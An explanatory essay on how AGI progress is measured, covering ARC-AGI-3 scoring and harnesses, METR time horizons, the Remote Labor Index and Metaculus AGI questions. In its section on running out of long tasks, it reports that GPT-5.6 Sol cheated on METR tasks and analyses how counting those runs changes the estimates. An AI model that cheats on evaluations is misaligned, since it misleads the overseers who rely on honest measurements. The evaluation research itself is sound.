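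The ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC-AGI series is meant to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that standard, so its designers look for tasks that ordinary people find easy and AI systems find hard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* rejects economic definitions of AGI because developers can "buy" skill at any known task with enough training data, so a test of learning needs tasks that nobody could have prepared for.

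In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of small coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. A typical puzzle takes people about 30 seconds in ARC-AGI-1 and about five minutes in ARC-AGI-2.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and rely only on ideas that small children have, such as that objects persist and bounce off one another. The games are turn-based, so reflexes don't matter. Each game's first level is easy. Later levels combine what the player has learned, and a million random moves must not be enough to win them.

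ARC Prize published 25 of the games as demonstrations and keeps the other 110 hidden. Scores for commercial models come from 55 of the hidden games.

The score depends on how many actions a system needs. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the system takes a actions, then

level score = (h / a)²

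A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels carry more weight, with the fifth counting five times as much as the first.

Suppose a game has five levels and the baseline is 10 actions for each. A system finishes the first level in 10 actions and the next two in 20 each, then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25, 0.25, 0 and 0. Weighted by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, they average 0.15, so the system scores 15 per cent on a game in which it finished three of the five levels. The overall score is the plain average across games.

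### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize recruited members of the public to a testing centre in San Francisco. The technical report describes 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants. Each person played for 90 minutes and was paid $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game solved. About ten people tried each game, and the designers considered it for the test only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt.

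The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's count, but changed this in April 2026 because a lucky early choice in one game could produce a count that nobody else could match. At the same time, it began giving slightly more than full credit, up to a cap, for beating the baseline on a level. The two changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

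ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) stated that "Humans score 100%." This is true of the panel as a whole, since at least two people finished every game, but most individuals did much worse. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones, only 145 of 342 attempts (42 per cent) finished the game. A typical adult who sat the whole test would therefore score well below 100. The median baseline is also more demanding than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

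### From under 1 per cent to 100

Every leading model scored below 1 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 launched in March. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* studied 160 recorded games to find out why the next models did no better. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions even though it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. It never recovered on the second level, which required the real rule.

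The scores then rose quickly. The table combines dates and scores from ARC Prize's *Results* with the harness comparisons described below.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | With retained reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50 | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78 | 38.3 (OpenAI's own run) |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
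| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | – | 100 |

By mid-November Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 99.09 on ARC-AGI-3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 97.72, so the best systems had saturated the test. It still separated weaker ones. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small solved 81.7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2 that month but scored only 2.55 on ARC-AGI-3.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its maximum reasoning setting, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understood a game's rules, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people, even in games they eventually solved.

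A system can score 100 without matching or beating the median player on every level, although ARC Prize said otherwise in April, because the extra credit for a fast level can make up for a slow one. Astra trailed the baseline on 4 per cent of levels in a run that scored 98.6.

There is also more than one way to measure "as efficiently as a human can". The test counts actions but not the cost of thinking. Astra learned from less experience with each game than people did, but it cost more than twenty-five times as much. Its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

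### What the two harnesses test

A game can take hundreds of moves, and the model chooses each one in a separate request. The harness determines what information carries over from one request to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness keeps only the notes the model chooses to write down and discards its hidden reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features built by the model's developer. For Astra, these features preserve the hidden reasoning and summarise the conversation when it gets too long, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

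The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory its developer designed for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed Astra's score of 99.9 next to GPT-5.6's 7.8, with a footnote saying Astra's run had changed two settings. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out, the like-for-like comparison under the Standard harness is 62.7 against 7.8. With retained reasoning, the closest comparison is 99.9 against the 38.3 OpenAI had measured for GPT-5.6. Both comparisons show a very large improvement.

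With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7 even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best result under the Standard harness. Difficulty keeping track of the game probably limited its Standard score more than difficulty working out the rules.

In April the technical report had ruled out harnesses for official scores, on the grounds that an AGI should not need outside help tailored to a task. There was good evidence for this rule. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another, so the gain evidently depended largely on the researchers' ingenuity. Retained reasoning is a different kind of help, because it contains nothing about the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI published its score of 38.3, Chollet said harnesses custom-made for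 the benchmark were off limits but general settings available to every customer were fair.

That boundary seems sensible. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, and that may be right. But the people who set the baseline could remember their earlier moves without writing them down, so if a system fails only when it loses its memory after every move, its failure doesn't show that it learns less well than they do.

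### What a pass can establish

In April, ARC Prize wrote, "We do not yet have AGI," and called its data on human players "the receipt". In September, it wrote that Astra "clears this bar", but that saturating the test was not proof of AGI and that ARC Prize was not claiming Astra was AGI. Knoop said there wasn't enough evidence to call Astra AGI. OpenAI was suggesting at the time that AGI had arrived or was close, so the September statement could look like a retreat.

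The two statements are consistent if passing the test is necessary for AGI. If every AGI could pass ARC-AGI-3, a system that fails is not an AGI, but a system that passes may or may not be one. Similarly, a learner in Britain who cannot read a number plate from 20 metres fails the driving test, but reading one is not enough to get a licence.

ARC Prize's definition refers to "any skill a human can" acquire, and no finite set of games could cover every such skill. ARC Prize acknowledges that these games have fixed rules and goals, unlike much of the real world. None of the games requires a player to remember something a week later, so a system could score 100 on them and still get zero for long-term storage on the thirty-three researchers' battery.

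However, ARC Prize's publicity encouraged people to expect more from a pass. Semafor reported in the spring that the foundation said the test would show when true AGI arrived. The April post began by saying that AGI is here "when a system can learn like a human". A reader could reasonably have concluded that a system would qualify as AGI if it learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people do.

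Passing is still evidence that a system is AGI, and its strength depends on how often systems that are not AGI would also pass. Suppose somebody thinks a new model has a 10 per cent chance of being AGI, and is sure that any AGI would pass. A pass should raise that estimate to about 53 per cent if one in ten of the other possible models would pass, but only to about 18 per cent if half of them would.

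There are reasons to think the more cautious figure is closer to the truth. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could train a model on many invented games of the same type, and promises only to discount the resulting gains as far as possible. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that comparing a system's action counts with those of humans shows how efficiently it behaves, but not what ability produced the behaviour. Two players can finish in the same number of moves with different ideas of how the game works, and only one of those ideas may be useful elsewhere.

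Missing the target rules out human-level intelligence only if reaching it is necessary for such intelligence and the test is fair. A score of 100 cannot be necessary, since most people would not get one. GPT-5.6's score of 7.78 also understated what it could do with its memory intact. ARC Prize's flat denial in April was well supported because the gap was enormous and the recorded games showed models misunderstanding simple rules. The same data would not have justified that denial if the best model had scored 60.

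### Are successor tests moving the goalposts?

ARC Prize plans to keep designing harder benchmarks and says it is considering how to test recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself) and open-ended innovation. Some people think the existing result should be enough. A Hacker News commenter, intenex, argued that if a harness lets a language model achieve a near-perfect score, the combination must effectively be AGI. If the designers replace every test that AI passes, it is fair to ask what result they would accept as sufficient.

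The best defence of replacing the tests is that, when ARC Prize did so, the new tests exposed weaknesses that most people don't share. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5 per cent with far more computing power, according to a statement by Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. Four months later, ARC Prize reported that o3 at its medium setting had scored about 3 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The average person scored 60 per cent, according to the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. GPT-5.6 likewise solved 92.5 per cent of ARC-AGI-2, but then scored 7.78 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, or 38.3 per cent with retained reasoning.

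The old tests had also become less trustworthy. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think translated numbers into the colours that ARC puzzles use, although the prompt mentioned neither the puzzles nor the colours. The model had evidently been trained on a lot of ARC data, but Chollet and colleagues could not tell how much this had helped its score.

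ARC Prize had already said before Astra's result that the tests would change. The technical report calls the residual gap "definitionally a moving target". In December 2024, Chollet said the process would end with the arrival of AGI, when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. ARC Prize did not try to explain away the 99.9 score, which still counts as a pass on ARC-AGI-3.

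On the other hand, the designers choose tasks because current AI fails at them. A low score on a new test therefore partly reflects that choice, and is weak evidence of how AI compares with people across everything people do. The same method could make almost anyone look deficient. A designer who studied one colour-blind adult could fill a test with red and green puzzles that most people would find easy. The person's low score would reveal a real weakness, but it would not show that they lacked general intelligence.

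Chollet's finishing line also lacks most parts of a complete target. It doesn't specify who has to try to invent the tasks, how long they should try, or how many people must find a task easy. A patient enough designer might always find another task. The line would be usable if, for instance, ARC Prize gave a named team a year and a fixed budget to find games that most adults can finish and the best AI system cannot, and agreed beforehand to accept the result if the team failed.

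ARC Prize's competition for open-source entries shows that a target can change even when the required score does not. In 2024 the grand prize required 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, and the best entry reached 53.5 per cent. The 2025 contest kept the 85 per cent threshold but switched to the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed it in results released in December 2026. An entrant from 2024 could fairly say that the goal had moved, even though the new test was a better measure of learning.

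The topics ARC Prize is now considering would be a bigger change. Humanity as a whole produces open-ended innovation, but few individuals could pass a demanding test of it, and hardly anyone could pass a test of recursive self-improvement. If the next benchmark drops the requirement that ordinary people find it easy, it will no longer measure the gap that ARC Prize set out to measure, and the complaint about moving goalposts will be justified. That complaint is weaker against the first three tests, because they kept the same idea of intelligence and the second and third each revealed a large gap that the previous test had missed.

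### Passing the Turing test

Turing's imitation game works the other way round from ARC-AGI-3: passing was supposed to count in a machine's favour, but failing proved little.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a three-party Turing test. An interrogator exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. The participants were 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. An interrogator who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time.

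Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the real person as the human in 73 per cent of its games. Jones and Bergen had told the model to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. With the same instructions, Meta's Llama 3.1 reached 56 per cent, which was not reliably different from guessing. Two systems without that persona did far worse, with GPT-4o at 21 per cent and ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns the user's words into questions, at 23 per cent.

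Without the persona, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human in 36 per cent of games, so they were right in 64 per cent. This fulfilled Turing's prediction, which allowed them to be right in up to 70 per cent, but they still chose the real person more often than the model. With a paragraph of instructions giving it a persona, they chose the model more often.

The result shows that a machine can pass for a person in a short conversation, which matters for fraud and online trust. It is much weaker evidence of general intelligence. ELIZA, which has no understanding, fooled almost a quarter of its interrogators, and Jones and Bergen treat the game as a test of how humanlike a system seems. A five-minute conversation is also too short to expose some serious gaps, such as the lack of long-term storage in GPT-4 and GPT-5.

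## How can progress be measured in units of human work?

The ARC-AGI-3 scale effectively ends at 100 per cent, so it can't measure how much better the next model is than one that already scores 100. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with no maximum. Its researchers time people on a set of tasks, then work out the task length, in human working time, at which an AI system's chance of completing the task falls to a stated rate, usually 50 per cent. That length is the system's *time horizon*.

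A two-hour horizon means that a system succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not that it can work alone for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps using tools, are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### From timed people to a time horizon

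Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours.

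The first step is to time people doing the tasks. METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average and recorded more than 800 attempts, which took a total of 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. METR estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which it had no usable timings.

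Next, each AI agent attempts every task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a graded score, the agent has to reach a threshold that represents human performance. The researchers then fit a curve to each agent's results:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's predicted chance of success and t is how long the task takes people. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Fitting the curve gives h and β for each agent, where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithms cancel and p = σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

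Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, using natural logarithms. The curve predicts that it will complete 80 per cent of 24-minute tasks, 36 per cent of four-hour tasks and 23 per cent of eight-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon is therefore 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon. That ratio is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80 per cent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 per cent horizons.

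These are averages over many tasks, and an agent's chances on a single task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently made some of these tasks much harder for it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives examples of how difficulty differs between people and AI. Some spatial puzzles are easy for people but hard for AI, while AI can quickly do some things that would take a person an extremely long time.

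### How fast the horizon has grown

GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had one of 110 minutes in 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days over that period, with a 95 per cent interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year.

Progress then seemed to speed up. METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, called it Time Horizon 1.1, and re-estimated 14 models. The horizon doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, or about sevenfold growth a year, and every 89 days for those released since 2024, or about seventeenfold.

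Part of the change came from the tasks. The old suite had given a doubling time of 165 days for models since 2023. The new one lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper although the models had not changed. METR thinks the new suite is better but says it measures a slightly different quantity. The new suite is like Edition 2 of the funder's invented exam, and a trend line that combines results from both suites should note the change.

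The table gives some horizons on the larger suite. The first four rows are figures METR published when it introduced the suite. It corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its later figures may differ a little. The last row is from the newsletter Understanding AI.

| Model | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.5–1.8 |
| o3 | 2.0 | 1.2–3.4 |
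| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 2.0–8.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 2.8–12.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 | 5–66 |

The intervals widen as the models improve, especially at the upper end. To find where an agent's success rate falls to one half, the researchers need many tasks that it usually fails, and they had few such tasks for Opus 4.6.

### Choosing a finishing line

A scale of hours has no endpoint, since a task can always be longer. Kwa and colleagues note that a future AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. The horizon therefore measures progress, but it becomes a target only when somebody stipulates a length that counts as general intelligence.

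Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work (167 hours), an idea they borrowed from Richard Ngo. He defined a "1-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people who have a month to do the same task, and argued that it would have to be better than people at writing large applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues also chose a month because new employees begin to be useful after about that long, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up the background to a job as a new employee does. They note that their forecast is for a one-month horizon on software tasks, which is a narrower condition than Ngo's.

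Once there is a finishing line, anyone can extrapolate to it:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Suppose the best system has a horizon of eight hours. A month of work is 20.9 times as long, which is about 4.4 doublings. Later systems will reach a one-month horizon in 17.5 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or in 31 months if it doubles every seven. METR's data support both doubling times, which give dates more than a year apart. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues' central estimate was that systems would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2029 if the long-run trend continued, while the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 suggested about 2027.

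A target has to specify a success rate as well as a task length. If the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of the 50 per cent one, reaching the same length at 80 per cent takes another 2.3 doublings, which is nine months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower. Gary Marcus, one of the thirty-three researchers behind the 2025 battery, would be stricter still. He complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50 per cent is a low bar when the main problem with generative AI has been its unreliability.

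Whether he is right depends on what the target is for. An employer who has to check every piece of work may get little from a system that fails half the time. Someone worried about misuse has reason to care about the 50 per cent figure, because an attacker can often try again. METR also can't simply switch to 99 per cent. It says this would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that one broken task could distort the result.

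### Running out of long tasks

The scale has no maximum, but the available tasks limit how much of it METR can measure. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and the other lengths are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this enlarged suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Almost all of the extrapolation from eight hours to 167 therefore lies in a range where the suite could not confirm it.

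The problem became much worse the following month, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. The result depended on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. The last column of the table applies the extrapolation above, with a doubling time of four months.

| Runs with cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Months until a 167-hour horizon |
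|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 | 5–40 | 15.5 |
| Left out | 71 | 13–11,400 | 5 |
| Count as successes | over 270 | – | already passed |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is nearly six years of full-time work. It is so high because excluding the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. The first and last rows differ by about 4.6 doublings, so the scoring rule alone shifts a projected date by about 18 months, more than the entire wait in the first row. At a seven-month doubling time, the shift would be 32 months.

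METR's standard method is to count runs in which the model cheated as failures. This is the easiest method to defend, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task. It could still understate the model's ability, since GPT-5.6 might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting the runs as successes credits the model with work it did not do. METR does not consider any of the three numbers robust. It judged from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 was not far ahead of other leading models, which suggests that the highest figure is wrong but does not establish the correct one. A contract or forecast based on "a horizon of 167 hours" would have led to a dispute if it had no rule for counting such runs.

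METR has since built harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include some far longer than any in the original suite and some that require judgment. Some of the models' abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

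### Whose hours are they?

How much work gets done in an hour depends on who does it. METR's contractors are skilled but new to each task. On a small set of real repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. If that ratio held for longer projects, a maintainer could do a month of a contractor's work in 9 to 33 hours. The AI agents' results fitted the contractors' times and were worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. A horizon is therefore best read as a comparison with a skilled person who is new to the task.

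The newcomers often failed, too. Only 286 of the 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR calculates task lengths from the successes alone. Those who gave up would presumably have needed more time, so the true lengths may be greater. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

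Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every task is twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon doubles and the slope stays the same, so the trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon, as Kwa and colleagues also say. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, for example, those tasks would look too short, and the trend would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not rule this out without more data from METR.

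Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the human sample is small and biased towards METR's peers, and concludes that it is hard to say what of substance we can learn from the graph. The first point is fair, since most of the contractors attended one of the world's top 100 universities. The conclusion goes too far, because an unrepresentative sample weakens the claim about "human" hours much more than a comparison of older and newer models on the same tasks.

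A deeper difficulty is that successive doublings may not be equal steps. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units in this way, so reports of exponential improvement may reflect the measure more than the ability. Fithian (2026) tested a version of this worry in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* by estimating the difficulty of each task length from the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly rose between two minutes and 30 minutes, then climbed steadily. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

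So some of the rapid growth in horizons as models passed through that easy stretch may reflect the scale. Above 30 minutes, Fithian's curve is close to the straight line that METR assumes, which is reassuring for the extrapolation from eight hours, but we can't tell from these tasks whether the line stays straight as far as a month.

### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, and a computer can mark the answers. Ordinary work often involves other people, unclear instructions and mistakes that are hard to undo. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that agents did worse on the messier ones, although performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. In later work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole piece of work than when automatic tests did.

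Agents' time horizons can be much shorter on real work inside AI companies than on test tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents completed real research tasks for the company's staff without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Their 50 per cent horizon in October was therefore no more than a few hours, whereas Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours on METR's tasks early in the year.

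In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He also extrapolates METR's chart using models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. At the same success rate, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google.

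Part of this gap comes from a difference in units. If the companies' estimates assume staff who know the code, METR's finding that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers would reduce a 33-fold gap to roughly two- to sevenfold. The rest probably comes from messier tasks and from the extrapolation. Naam also argues that horizons on real work are growing much more slowly than forecast, and the OpenAI data support him for 80 per cent success. Growth looks faster at lower success rates. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months.

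Even a perfect measure of software work would leave out most of what people mean by general intelligence. A system with a 16-hour horizon on software might still be unable to do what Marcus gives as an example, which is to watch a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discuss the plot sensibly. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a system could have a horizon of a month in programming and a few minutes in something else.

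### Counting money instead of hours

Employers usually want to know what a piece of work costs, and hours are only part of the cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", which METR proposed in July 2026. Researchers give an AI agent and people the same goal and compare how much each improves the result for a given budget. The agent tends to do better with small budgets and people with large ones, and the expenditure horizon is the budget at which they do equally well.

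METR measured expenditure horizons on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, a figure METR calls very uncertain. The horizons of six AI models ranged from $0 to $3,300. This measure gives credit for partial progress and includes the cost of computing, which a time horizon leaves out. It has been applied to only one project so far.

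*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which several of the thirty-three researchers co-wrote, covers a much wider range of paid work. Its 240 projects include game development, architecture, product design, animation and data analysis, and most are jobs that freelancers had already done and agreed to sell as samples. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the largest took more than 100 hours and cost over $10,000.

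Each project has a written brief, the files needed for the job and the work that the professional delivered. An AI agent receives the brief and the files. Three human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The main score, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

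Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standard. In October 2025 few cases were close. Agents delivered eight-second videos when the brief asked for eight minutes, and houses whose appearance changed between views. The best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent, or six of 240 projects.

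In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 per cent at its high effort setting, compared with about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best result had risen from six projects to roughly a hundred in 13 months. The score measures the share of these projects that an agent can complete acceptably, so it does not show that AI could take over 41 per cent of freelance work, let alone of all jobs.

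The projects come from only 23 of the 64 categories on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, so they do not represent all freelance work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), and work in a team (such as project management). They also excluded jobs whose results take time to appear and jobs that evaluators could not easily inspect in a web browser, which ruled out much programming. They warn that an agent with a perfect score could still be worse than people at the excluded work.

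The automation rate also gives every project the same weight, so a logo counts as much as a building design. By value, Manus earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, which is less than half its automation rate. Either figure is a legitimate summary, but anyone setting a target of "half of remote work" would have to specify whether that means half of the projects or half of their value.

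Human judgment makes the index more realistic than an automatic test, but harder to check. The evaluators spent an average of 11 minutes on each piece of work and agreed with one another 94.4 per cent of the time. High agreement is easy to reach when almost all the work fails, since two people who each rejected 97 per cent of it at random would also agree about 94 per cent of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Four projects in ten now pass, so a flaw that an evaluator misses in 11 minutes matters much more than it did in 2025.

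The index is in one respect a demanding test of general intelligence. Each professional did a project in their own trade, and hardly anyone could match all of them at animation, architecture and data analysis. A score of 100 would therefore require a wider range of skills than any one person has, and a score of 41 might too.

However, an agent never has to carry anything over from one project to the next, or between METR's original tasks, so neither measure tests long-term storage. ARC-AGI-3 does not test it either.

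## What does a forecast about a stipulated target say about general intelligence?

Extending METR's trend line gives a date for one stipulated target. Forecasting sites and surveys get dates for other targets by asking people. A forecasting question needs *resolution criteria*, the written conditions that decide how it is settled, so the forecast is strictly about those conditions, though journalists often report the date as a prediction of AGI. The forecast's relevance to general intelligence depends on how closely the criteria match that concept and on whether the forecasters had read them.

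### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, which it combines into a community estimate. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests for a single AI system:

- It passes a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, the text-only award in a chatbot contest that has since ended.
- It scores at least 90 per cent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests what a pronoun refers to. If a trophy won't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, which of them is too big?
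- It matches the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. It must work from images of the pages and have seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training.
- It learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the ordinary controls, and explores all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has harder tests:

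- The system passes a two-hour Turing test in which people can send text, images and audio, and the judges ask difficult questions to unmask the machine.
- It controls a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.
- It averages 90 per cent on a wide-ranging set of exam questions compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75 per cent in every subject.
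- It solves 90 per cent of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem.

Both questions require one "unified" system, not a bundle of specialised programs. In the wording Matuschak quotes, the system should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or identify objects while it plays the video game. The tasks are also supposed to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

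Manifold, a play-money prediction market, reproduces three ways to settle the general question. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets every condition, a system's developers can state confidently and credibly that it would meet them, or the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses can decide by majority vote. A company could therefore settle the question without running the tests if people found its statement credible.

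In February 2026, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, considered three of the four weak conditions met. In his view, GPT-4.5 had passed an equivalent Turing test, GPT-3 had passed the Winograd challenge, and GPT-4 had reached the SAT score, leaving only the Atari game unmet.

That count involves three different systems, and the question requires one. Newer models can very probably do all three things, so the main obstacle to meeting the unified-system clause may now be proving that one system can do them. The SAT condition is also hard to verify, because AI companies rarely publish their training data and outsiders can't check that a model saw fewer than ten exams. The Turing test result is open to dispute too. GPT-4.5 passed in five-minute conversations, but Metaculus's administrators have pointed out that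 Loebner judges asked the chatbots Winograd questions, which suggests tougher questioning.

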